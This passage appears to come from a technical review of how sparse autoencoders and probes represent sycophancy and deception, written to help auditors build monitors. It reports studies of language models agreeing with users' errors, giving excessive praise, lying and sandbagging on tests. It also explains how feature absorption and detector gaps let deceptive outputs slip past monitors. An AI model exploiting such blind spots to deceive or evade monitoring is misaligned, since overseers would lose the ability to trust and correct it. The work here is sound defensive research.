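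This is less than a + b whenever α is above 0. With a = b = 1, it falls from 2 to 1.41 as α rises from 0 to 1. The lemma also covers TopK SAEs, where full absorption reduces the active latents needed from two to one, so the dictionary can use another active latent to reconstruct something else. Changing how a dictionary enforces sparsity therefore does not remove the incentive to absorb.

Small experiments by Chanin and colleagues are consistent with this account. They trained a dictionary of four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one feature occurred only together with another, the general latent did not activate if the specific feature was present. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was partial. The general latent's value fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both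 features were present, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would miss those cases too.

Suppose that omissions make up 30% of deceptive texts and that a narrow latent absorbs all of them. A monitor on the general latent then has a recall of at most 70%, and if it catches 90% of the other deceptive texts, its recall is 63%. Lowering the threshold does not help, because the general latent is zero on omissions. Monitoring the narrow latent as well would close the gap, but the auditor has to find it first, and its label may not mention deception, just as the label "short" does not mention S. An auditor with labelled examples could copy the first-letter method by training a probe, collecting the texts that the probe catches and the general latent misses, and checking which latents are active on them.

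First letters are an unusually clear-cut case because every word has exactly one and the model learns them reliably. A model may not represent omissions as a special case of deception, in which case this gap would not arise. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts and measures partial absorption, where the main latents account for only some of what the probe detects.

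A strong sparsity setting can have the opposite effect and eliminate the narrow latents. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when one shared latent for "fruit" is cheaper than separate latents for apple, banana and pear. (They call this absorption too, although here it is the general latent that survives.) Suppose that k members of the family are present at once, that each differs from the shared direction by a perpendicular remainder of length r, and that every active latent costs λ. Separate latents cost kλ and leave no error. The shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of kr², so it is cheaper when

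λ > r²k / (k − 1)

With three fruits and a remainder of 0.5, the switch comes at λ = 0.375. In artificial data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. So whether a dictionary has one unit or three can depend on a number the researcher chose, even when the underlying model is the same.

### Many latents for one quantity

Narrow latents can also be pieces of a single dimension. The best-known example is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, then reconstructed the model's activations using one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group's reconstruction showed the seven days arranged in a circle, and another's showed the same for the months.

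Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circle for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes four days after Friday. When Engels and colleagues moved an activation around the circle, the model's answer changed in the way they predicted. A list of seven latents, one for each day, would not record that Monday is next to Tuesday.

A dictionary can divide a quantity that lies on a circle into any number of pieces. An ordinary latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single latent can pick out a set of cases only if such a boundary separates them from all other cases. No single latent can therefore pick out the middle of a quantity that lies along a straight line. But a flat boundary can cut off any arc of a circle, so each latent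 can cover a different arc.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a plain circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the SAEs divided the circle into progressively shorter arcs. The loss fell slightly with each increase, and a circle could take up dozens of latents before the improvement levelled off. Only the angle varies around a circle, so the 24 latents are pieces of one quantity, just as 24 bands of blood pressure would be ranges of one measurement and not 24 diseases.

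Dividing a graded quantity among many latents can leave fewer for other concepts. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a manifold (a smooth shape such as a curve or surface), and all the others were on-off features. Adding latents to the manifold kept reducing the loss slowly, so most latents went there, and a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. A rare concept such as deception could be among those left out. Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they let the points vary in their distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped dividing the shape into small pieces, and real features may resemble that case.

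There is better evidence that real dictionaries fragment graded concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined concepts such as years, colours and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving activations gradually from one value to the next changed the model's output smoothly, as we would expect if the model uses these concepts as continuous quantities. But in five types of SAE, many partly redundant latents each covered a limited range of values. Ideally, the same few latents would be active for every value, and only their strengths would change. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

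Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why dictionaries trained with different seeds disagree. A curve, like the plane in the artificial dataset described earlier, can be covered in many ways that work about equally well. Steering with one piece can fail because it pushes the activation in a straight line off the curve.

An ordered arrangement does not prove that a concept is continuous. In ordinary text, weekday activations appear between the positions of the seven days. To test whether the surrounding text could have shifted them there, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) takes thousands of passages ending in a weekday and substitutes each of the seven days in turn, keeping the preceding text the same. If the context shifts all seven days together, an activation can fall between Monday and Tuesday without representing a meaning between the two. An auditor who finds latents for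 mild, warm and extravagant praise would need a similar control before treating them as points on one scale.

### Finding the pieces that belong together

Researchers can try to reassemble a quantity that a dictionary has divided. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine between their directions, as one of them explains in a comment on the forum post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. This works best when the pieces are small. If 24 latents point to evenly spaced positions on a flat circle, neighbours are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.97. With seven latents the cosine is 0.62, below the usual threshold of 0.7, and with four it is zero.

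Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to group latents, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. The cosine between directions did not recover the three groups. Measures based on which latents are active together did better. One of these, an Ising model, estimates whether each latent makes another more or less likely to be active after accounting for all the others. It can link latents that are never active together, because a strong negative association also suggests that two latents may cover different parts of the same quantity.

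The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias when applied to a whole dictionary without labels. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. Political bias and uncertainty are closer to safety concepts than weekdays are, so the method is worth trying on sycophancy or deception. But the comparison of measures used only nine latents, and Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping after training as an unreliable workaround because many latents respond to more than one thing.

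### Training dictionaries to keep their general latents

Another approach is to change the training. A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each including all the smaller ones. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 8,192, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions.

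This discourages absorption when the general latent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the specific one. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is not. If "starts with S" does not activate on the word "short", the smallest dictionary's reconstruction loses the information about the letter and its error rises, so training favors keeping the general latent active. However, early latents tend to represent broad and frequent features, so a general latent for deception might come too late in the order to benefit.

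Jin and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call cross-sample consistency regularization, or C²R. It adds a penalty that looks at a whole batch of texts. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar direction and adds

ρ² × (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine between the two directions (or zero if the cosine is negative), and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared values across the batch. In a batch with 100 deceptive texts, 10 of which are omissions, separate latents for deception and omission give a sum in brackets of √100 + √10, or about 13.2. With absorption, the general latent is active on 90 texts and the combined latent has the value √2 on 10, so the sum is √90 + √20, or about 14.0, and absorption now has the larger penalty. The factor ρ² widens the difference, because it is zero for the separate latents, whose directions are perpendicular,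 and one half for the general and combined latents.

Jin and colleagues compared both remedies with Batch TopK, a standard design that limits the average number of active latents across a batch, and with OrtSAE, which penalizes latents for having similar directions. The table shows absorption rates and a fidelity score, which measures how well the model's output is preserved when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. A score of 1 means the output is unchanged, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than setting the activations to zero.

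| Design | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Absorption, Qwen3 8B | Fidelity, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% | 0.962 |
| C²R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 0.960 |

The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs. Matryoshka had the least absorption, by more than the variation between runs would explain. Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because it keeps the fidelity of the standard design, but Matryoshka's 0.002 loss of fidelity seems small enough to accept for an auditor who is mainly worried about missed cases. Matryoshka was also the best of the five designs tested at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier, followed by C²R.

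Both methods have other drawbacks. Matryoshka SAEs take more compute to train, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) notes that their latents can still be redundant and change between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling therefore retrain the dictionary repeatedly and carry over the latents that contribute most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds, they had a core of 197 latents that they could reuse in new dictionaries. Doubling the strength of the C²R penalty reduced absorption on Gemma from 5.9% to 4.3%, but it also reduced fidelity from 0.963 to 0.952. The penalty may also merge distinct features that have similar directions, which could include two kinds of deception that an auditor wants to tell apart.

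### Testing latents on new texts

Most concepts lack the ready-made labels that first letters have. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that needs no labels. They collected 15 passages that activate a latent, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and defined the latent's sensitivity as the fraction of new passages that activated it. They gave the model passages rather than a written description of the latent because descriptions were sometimes too general, which made the new texts less likely to activate it.

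Most latents had high sensitivity, but the average fell as dictionaries grew. It was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Sensitivity also fell with size in seven other types of SAE, including Matryoshka.

Some latents with clear labels still failed to activate on many new passages. In one of the million-latent dictionaries, 1,347 of the latents tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning another language model could predict their activity well from a description. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Poorly matched passages did not explain the failures, since human raters who did not know where each passage came from judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared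 with 83% of passages that did activate it.

These averages probably make the dictionaries look better than they are, because Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that need more than a short stretch of text to activate. At the largest size, they excluded 79% of the latents they sampled. Latents for deception may well be both rare and dependent on context.

High sensitivity also does not rule out absorption. If a narrow latent activates on all omissions in place of the general deception latent, the passages that activate the general latent will include no omissions, and a language model asked for similar passages will probably write ordinary lies too. The general latent could then have a sensitivity of 1.0 and still miss 30% of deceptive texts. To find that gap, an auditor needs examples of deception, including omissions, collected without using the latent.

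## Sycophancy: agreement, praise and what they share

People have to agree on what counts as an example of a concept before they can collect examples without relying on a latent, and for sycophancy they often do not. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". Those words cover at least two behaviours, since a model can accept a user's mistake without praising the user, or call the user brilliant while correcting the mistake.

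### What experts count as sycophancy

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours that researchers call sycophantic by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether the model expresses them openly or through framing, omission and tone. The table shows how many papers cover each of the eight cells. Some papers cover several.

| Directed at | Explicit | Implicit |
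|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | Endorses the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting the error (11) |
| Opinions | Adopts or validates the opinion (30) | Selects or frames information to favour it (16) |
| Personal traits | Praises the user's ability, character or work (12) | Lowers standards or shows deference (1) |
| Emotions | Validates feelings whether or not this is warranted (11) | Softens or omits feedback to keep the user comfortable (5) |

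Much of the evidence about sycophancy therefore comes from a single cell, in which a model gives up a correct answer. Benchmarks that cover different cells can also produce contradictory rankings. Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which challenges models' factual answers, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests how models respond to personal dilemmas and requests for advice.

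The team then asked 106 researchers to rate 24 descriptions of AI behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% of them agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours qualify. The intraclass correlation for a single expert was 0.184 (95% confidence interval 0.117 to 0.312), so only about 18% of the variance in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviours. The rest came from noise and from differences between the experts, including any tendency of one expert to give higher ratings throughout.

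The average rating across all 106 experts was nevertheless very reliable, at 0.960. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.184, the average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of only 0.40, and it takes 18 experts to reach 0.80. An auditor who asks one or two colleagues to label sycophancy could end up with a probe for those colleagues' personal definitions. Agreement might be better on real transcripts, since the experts rated short descriptions without context.

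The averages show that the boundary is contested for implicit behaviours directed at the user as a person. Experts gave these an average rating of 0.14, close to neutral, compared with 1.15 for explicit behaviours directed at the person. They counted unwarranted praise as sycophantic, but mostly did not count a deferential tone. Explicit and implicit behaviours directed at the user's position received similar ratings (1.13 and 1.20). The finer distinctions, between facts and opinions and between traits and emotions, made no significant difference to the ratings, although 24 descriptions are too few to rule out small effects.

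### What people notice in conversations

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to read conversations with chatbots and rate the chatbots. Across three samples with 877 participants, the team reduced 30 questionnaire items to eight. The answers formed three facets: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without questioning it), obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation).

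The three facets were moderately correlated, at 0.44 to 0.58 in the final sample, and a three-factor model fitted the answers significantly better than a single-factor model. Rehani and colleagues also estimated that a general factor accounted for 70% of the variance in total scores in the second sample and 61% in the third. These results are consistent with a hierarchy, with sycophancy at the top and the three facets beneath it, but they cannot establish one. With only three facets, a model that places a general factor above them fits exactly as well as one in which they are merely correlated.

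The design may also have strengthened the general factor. In the second and third samples, the chatbots were instructed either to be agreeable and flattering or to challenge the user. Instructions that raise agreement and flattery together will make the two correlate across conversations, even if they rarely occur together in ordinary use.

The facets' opposite correlations with trust are better evidence for dividing the concept. Participants trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two samples) and excited chatbots more (0.24 and 0.25). The total score doesn't show either relationship because it correlated only weakly with trust (−0.08 and −0.11). Robins and Guze wanted this kind of evidence for psychiatric diagnoses, though applying their reasoning to chatbots is an inference. However, the same people rated both sycophancy and trust, so a general liking for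 a chatbot could have influenced both ratings.

Language models seem to separate the facets of sycophancy less clearly than people do when rating conversations. On a five-point scale, people scored the flattering chatbots about 0.4 points higher on excitement than the challenging ones. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini rated a larger set of conversations from the same source, and their scores differed by 1.9 to 2.2 points. Training data labelled by a language model could therefore make sycophancy look more like a single concept than it does to people.

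### Agreement and praise inside a model

People's ratings cannot show how a model produces agreement and praise. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for both behaviours in the activations of several open models. They started with a grid that compares the model's answer with both the user's claim and the truth.

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong |
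|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model also answers 5, that is sycophantic agreement. To avoid counting ignorance as sycophancy, the team kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time when no user had suggested an answer. The questions came from nine datasets covering arithmetic and simple facts.

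They varied praise independently by adding phrases such as "You are brilliant" to some replies. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor so that praise for a simple subtraction would clearly be excessive.

For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction:

w = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

They recorded the activations at the end of the reply and scored new replies by the dot product of their activations with w. They then combined the directions from the nine datasets into one main direction per behaviour and layer, and compared these main directions.

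In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07. From layer 30 onwards they partly converged again. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with cosines below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

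In early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier mistook 42% of sycophantic agreements for genuine ones, but only 0.24% for disagreement. In late layers, it mistook fewer than 8% for genuine agreement. So the model seems to represent whether the reply agrees with the user in earlier layers than it represents whether the shared answer is right.

The team then steered the models along each direction. The table shows the change in the targeted behaviour and the largest change in either of the other two behaviours, in percentage points, averaged over all layers.

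| Direction | Qwen3-30B: target | Qwen3-30B: others | Llama 3.1 8B: target | Llama 3.1 8B: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering was selective at only 11% to 63% of layers, depending on the model and behaviour. Similarly, in later layers, removing a behaviour's own directions made that behaviour undetectable, but removing another behaviour's directions did not.

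Effects were smaller on harder questions. On questions based on popular misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's false claim 49.8% of the time. Steering against sycophantic agreement reduced this rate by 4.5 points and changed genuine agreement by only 0.2 points. In conversations where the user kept pressing a false belief, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. However, the two directions produced similar increases in how often the model reversed its position, at 0.14 and 0.10 more reversals.

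The evidence on praise is narrower. The researchers measured the effect of steering by having the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective, which is quite different from unprompted flattery in a long reply.

### Separate features, or two properties combined

Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ only in whether the shared answer is true. A model with one feature for agreement and another for truth could therefore produce both directions without a feature for sycophantic agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not make this argument, but their numbers fit it well.

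Let a be the direction for agreeing with the user and t the direction for a true answer, and suppose the two are perpendicular. The four cells of the grid are then:

genuine agreement: a + t

sycophantic agreement: a − t

correct disagreement: −a + t

incorrect disagreement: −a − t

If the cells are equally common, the difference in means for sycophantic agreement points along a − t, and the one for genuine agreement along a + t. The cosine between them is

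(‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²)

In early layers, where the model has presumably not yet computed whether the answer is right, t is short and the cosine between the two directions is close to 1. The cosine is 0.99 when t is 7% as long as a, and falls to 0.07 when t is 93% as long. The directions diverge because the model represents truth more strongly, which doesn't require a new feature.

Two shared properties could also explain the selective steering. When the user is wrong, both terms in a − t push the model towards the user's answer, because a increases agreement and −t increases false answers. When the user is right, a still pushes the model towards the user's answer but −t pushes it away, so the effects roughly cancel and genuine agreement hardly changes.

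As in the coloured-shapes problem, "sycophantic agreement" may be a combination like "blue square", with a direction that works well for steering even though the model represents only the two parts. One could check this by finding a truth direction using plain statements, with no user involved, then removing it and testing whether a probe can still separate the two kinds of agreement.

The answer would matter for monitoring. If a and t are equally long, a false statement unrelated to anything the user said would score half as high on a − t as sycophantic agreement does, so the monitor would partly be detecting falsehoods. Even so, the results count against a single overactive "agreement" feature, because such a feature could not distinguish agreeing with a truth from agreeing with an error.

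### When praise becomes excessive

Praise has no equivalent of the correct answer, so the 2025 experiment avoided the problem by making all of its praise excessive. In a later study, *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the excess directly. They score a reply as

excess = max(0, P − W)

Here P is the amount of praise in the reply and W is the amount that the situation warrants. W rises with the quality of the user's contribution relative to what one would expect from that user. A five-year-old who solves an easy sum deserves more praise than an engineer who does the same. The full measure is a weighted sum of the excess praise for the person, the effort and the result.

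Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies as excessive or not, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.74. Two experienced schoolteachers, who received only a definition of praise, reached 0.58. Kappa and the intraclass correlation are different statistics, but people seem to agree more easily on a narrow question with full context than on the general question of what counts as sycophantic.

The amount of praise alone predicted the researchers' labels with an AUROC of 0.851, and adding the context raised this to 0.919. For the teachers' labels, the AUROC rose from 0.758 to 0.843. Even a perfect latent for praise would therefore give an auditor an incomplete detector of sycophantic praise, because how much praise is excessive depends on the user and the task.

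Models adjust their praise only weakly to how much is warranted. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's conversations into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12, while the praise the model gave rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Excessive praise also depended heavily on the subject. It appeared in 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% of replies about economics and 0.3% about chemistry. An audit that used only questions with definite answers, as most research on sycophantic agreement has done, would have missed nearly all of the excessive praise.

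### Three motives for agreeing

Sycophancy might also divide according to why a model goes along with the user. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) proposed three modes based on personality psychology: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They claim only that a model may represent these modes differently, not that it has such motives in a human sense.

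They wrote a paragraph describing a person of each type, plus a neutral one, and had Gemma 2 9B play these four characters in 948 situations that put it under social pressure. For each situation, they recorded each character's activation at the end of the prompt and subtracted the neutral character's. This removed the effect of the situation's content, which otherwise obscured the differences between characters.

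A clustering algorithm separated the modes perfectly without labels, and probes identified them with 100% accuracy from layer 14, the earliest layer examined. The replies were much harder to tell apart. Given only the text, GPT-4o-mini identified which of five characters was behind a reply 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. (The fifth character was instructed to resist social pressure.) It correctly identified 72% of approval-seeking replies but only 19% of conflict-avoiding ones, usually mistaking them for warm ones. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had almost the same overall accuracy.

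Jain and colleagues interpret the contrast as evidence of distinct modes behind similar behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the probe could succeed just by detecting which instructions were in the prompt, since each character came from one fixed paragraph and the probe used activations from before the model had generated any text. Instructions to reply as a pirate, a lawyer or a poet would probably be just as easy to separate, and that would not show that a model has three natural kinds of reply.

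The tidy clusters are not evidence of natural boundaries either, because no character was half warm and half anxious. Extending Kendell and Jablensky's zone-of-rarity test to this experiment is an inference, but the test could not show a natural boundary without such intermediate characters. A study that recruited only people with very low or very high blood pressure would also find two clean clusters.

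### Testing the modes without the instructions

Jain and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote 80 further scenarios with no character description, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones, in which the situation itself was meant to produce the mode. A new probe, trained on some of these scenarios and tested on others, separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22.

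This rules out the instructions as the only source of the separation, but it introduces another, because each mode had its own kind of trigger. The warmth scenarios had a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, the approval scenarios offered a promotion or recognition, and the conflict scenarios involved someone hostile. A probe that detected vulnerability, rewards and threats in the text would score just as well. The activations again preceded the reply, so a model that went on to resist the pressure would give the same result.

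In a more demanding test, the team applied a probe trained on the characters to the scenarios without them. It did little better than chance (33%), with an accuracy of 35% at layer 18 and 45% at layer 22. The character descriptions had shifted all the activations by a large constant amount. After the team removed this offset by standardizing each set separately, accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, but did not exceed 65% at any other layer.

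The transfer at layer 22 is the best evidence for the modes, since neither the fixed paragraphs nor the scenarios can explain it alone. But the paragraphs and scenarios share vocabulary. The approval-seeking character cares about "recognition, approval, belonging, or opportunity", and the scenarios for that mode offered recognition, promotion and belonging. Representations of those topics could account for much of the transfer. A better design would put every trigger both in scenarios where the model yields and in scenarios where it stands firm, then test whether the probe predicts which happens.

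The intervention results provide limited support for the modes. Adding eight approval-seeking directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of that mode's effect on the output. The figures for warmth and conflict avoidance were 86% and 40%, but both varied so much between situations that they are hard to interpret. Removing up to 32 of a mode's directions had little effect. On a scale where 0 is the effect of removing random directions and 1 is the effect of deleting the layer's entire output, no mode scored above 0.07.

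That low score may be due more to the intervention than to the modes. The team removed the directions at one layer and one token, so later layers could still recover the information by attending to the character description in earlier tokens. The team also has not yet tried steering the model from one mode into another, which would be closer to what Vennemeyer and colleagues did for agreement and praise.

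All three modes (warmth, conflict avoidance and approval seeking) also move activations away from neutral in partly the same directions, and this shared part accounts for about 40% of the variance in the shifts. The average shifts for warmth and conflict avoidance have a cosine similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for approval seeking and conflict avoidance.

### Steering several forms at once

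Researchers have often steered sycophancy with one direction. Chen and colleagues, for example, did so with "persona vectors", directions for character traits that they extract automatically. This can work even if sycophancy has separate parts because, according to Vennemeyer and colleagues, a difference in means overlaps with all the behaviours mixed together in its examples. Suppose the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise are perpendicular and equally long. A direction built from an even mixture of the two then has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so steering along it changes both. Successful steering therefore does not show that a concept is a single unit. Steering with a broad "anti-sycophancy" direction also risks suppressing agreement with users who are right.

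Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) used SAEs in *No Matter Who You Are* and found a different sort of common element. They started from the idea that training turns a model that continues text into one that talks to somebody, and looked for latents that respond to the presence of a listener, a property they call addressivity. They compared pairs of inputs with the same content but different cues, such as an instruction to respond to a user and an instruction to continue a text, and picked the latents whose average activity differed most. As a check, they prevented the models from writing along these latents' directions, which in most cases made the models worse at working out who was being spoken to in group conversations.

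Steering with these latents changed several forms of sycophancy together. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, steered with one latent that is more active when the context implies a listener and another that is more active when it does not.

| Measure | Steered away from a listener | Unsteered | Steered towards a listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
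| Validates the user in a moral dilemma | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Accepts the user's framing of the dilemma | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Turns before changing its stance in a debate | 3.76 | 3.18 | 2.39 |

Across all the latents and benchmarks, 58 of 60 comparisons in this model were statistically significant and in the expected direction, as were 54 of 60 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. In the versions of the two models without instruction tuning, only 4 of 64 were. Random latents had no such effect.

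Separate behaviours can share a cause, just as alcohol impairs both speech and balance. Sun and colleagues' measurements show that forms of sycophancy can change in opposite directions. The instruction-tuned Gemma scored much higher than the original model on validating users in moral dilemmas (0.50 against 0.04), but lower on accepting their framing (0.24 against 0.35). None of the benchmarks measured explicit praise, so it is unknown whether the same latents affect it.

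The team also extracted a latent for sycophancy and tested whether it depends on the listener latent. In the instruction-tuned Llama, setting the listener latent to zero reduced the sycophancy latent's activity almost to zero, on both moral dilemmas and factual questions. In Gemma, the sycophancy latent's activity fell by 74% on moral dilemmas but rose by 11% on factual questions. The connection varies with the model and the kind of question. A keyword search for "sycophancy" would probably miss the listener latents too.

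### Choosing units for a sycophancy monitor

The case for separating agreement from praise is the strongest, because it rests on several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. Members of the public rate the two as distinct parts of sycophancy, and excessive praise is concentrated in subjects where there is often no correct answer for the model to abandon. Their directions in activation space are also nearly perpendicular, and steering can change one with little effect on the other. An auditor should monitor them separately and not treat an improvement in one as evidence about the other.

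A monitor for sycophantic agreement also needs to distinguish true claims from false ones, or it will penalize the model for correctly agreeing with users. It matters more for monitoring than for steering whether sycophantic agreement is a single feature or a combination of agreement and falsehood, because the combination could cause false alarms in a monitor. An auditor checking for sycophantic praise needs a score and a threshold that depends on the context, and none of the studies here supports dividing praise into categories inside the model.

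It is too early to build separate monitors for warmth, approval seeking and conflict avoidance. The evidence comes from one model, and the experimenters supplied the differences that the probes detected. Separate monitors would be worth building if the three modes also predicted something else, such as which training method reduces the sycophancy.

A broad sycophancy score can still help to select transcripts for people to read, since raters perceive something common to the different forms of sycophancy and a few latents can change several of them together. It is a poor basis for ranking models because the ranking can depend heavily on which behaviours go into the score, as Gemini's opposite positions on SycEval and ELEPHANT show.

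## Deception: one detector or several

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that lie detectors often miss cases where a model drops a correct answer to agree with a user, even though the model would otherwise call its new answer false. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true statements from false ones, and on sycophantic answers the probes did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

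### What counts as deception

People use "deception" for several behaviours. Suppose a chatbot is selling a laptop with a six-hour battery, which the maker has recalled as a fire risk.

| Behaviour | What the chatbot does | Contradicts its own belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest falsehood | Believes eight hours and says eight | No |
| Lie | Believes six hours and says eight | Yes |
| Exaggeration | Believes six hours and says "it lasts all day" | Partly |
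| Omission | Says six hours and leaves out the recall | No |

Strategic deception is lying, exaggerating or omitting in order to reach a goal, such as closing the sale.

A detector that compares statements with the facts would flag the honest falsehood and miss the omission. A detector that looks for a conflict between statement and belief would correctly ignore the honest falsehood but still miss the omission. A detector that looks for an intention to mislead might catch all the deceptive cases, but it could also flag the villain in a short story.

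Researchers cannot observe a model's beliefs directly, so they usually infer them from what the model says consistently when it has no reason to lie. Role-play complicates this. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when the user has asked the model to play a conspiracy theorist. The paper's reason is that users see the same false content either way. A company that runs a storytelling app would probably consider it a false alarm if a detector flagged that reply.

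The labels can also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) presents evidence that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. It also reports label noise in a set of hazardous-knowledge tests that several of the studies below use.

### Sixteen types and 2,000 probes

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes for particular types of deception work better than a general one. They gave Gemma 2 9B an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, followed by the same factual statement, and trained a probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not just learn whether the statement was true.

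Natarajan and colleagues first trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject. But a probe can learn anything that differs between two instructions, and some of those differences may have little to do with deception.

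The team then wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, exaggeration, evasion, concealment and forgery. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies, which included lies told under pressure, fictional scenarios and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
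|---|---|
| General instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate replies | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The gains from type-specific probes varied widely. In a game where the model had to convince the user of something false, the general probe scored 0.984 and the best type-specific probe scored 0.985. On sandbagging, a probe for concealment raised the score from 0.518 to 0.657. The largest gain was on a dataset of lies about well-known facts, where a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697.

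### Choosing a probe after seeing the results

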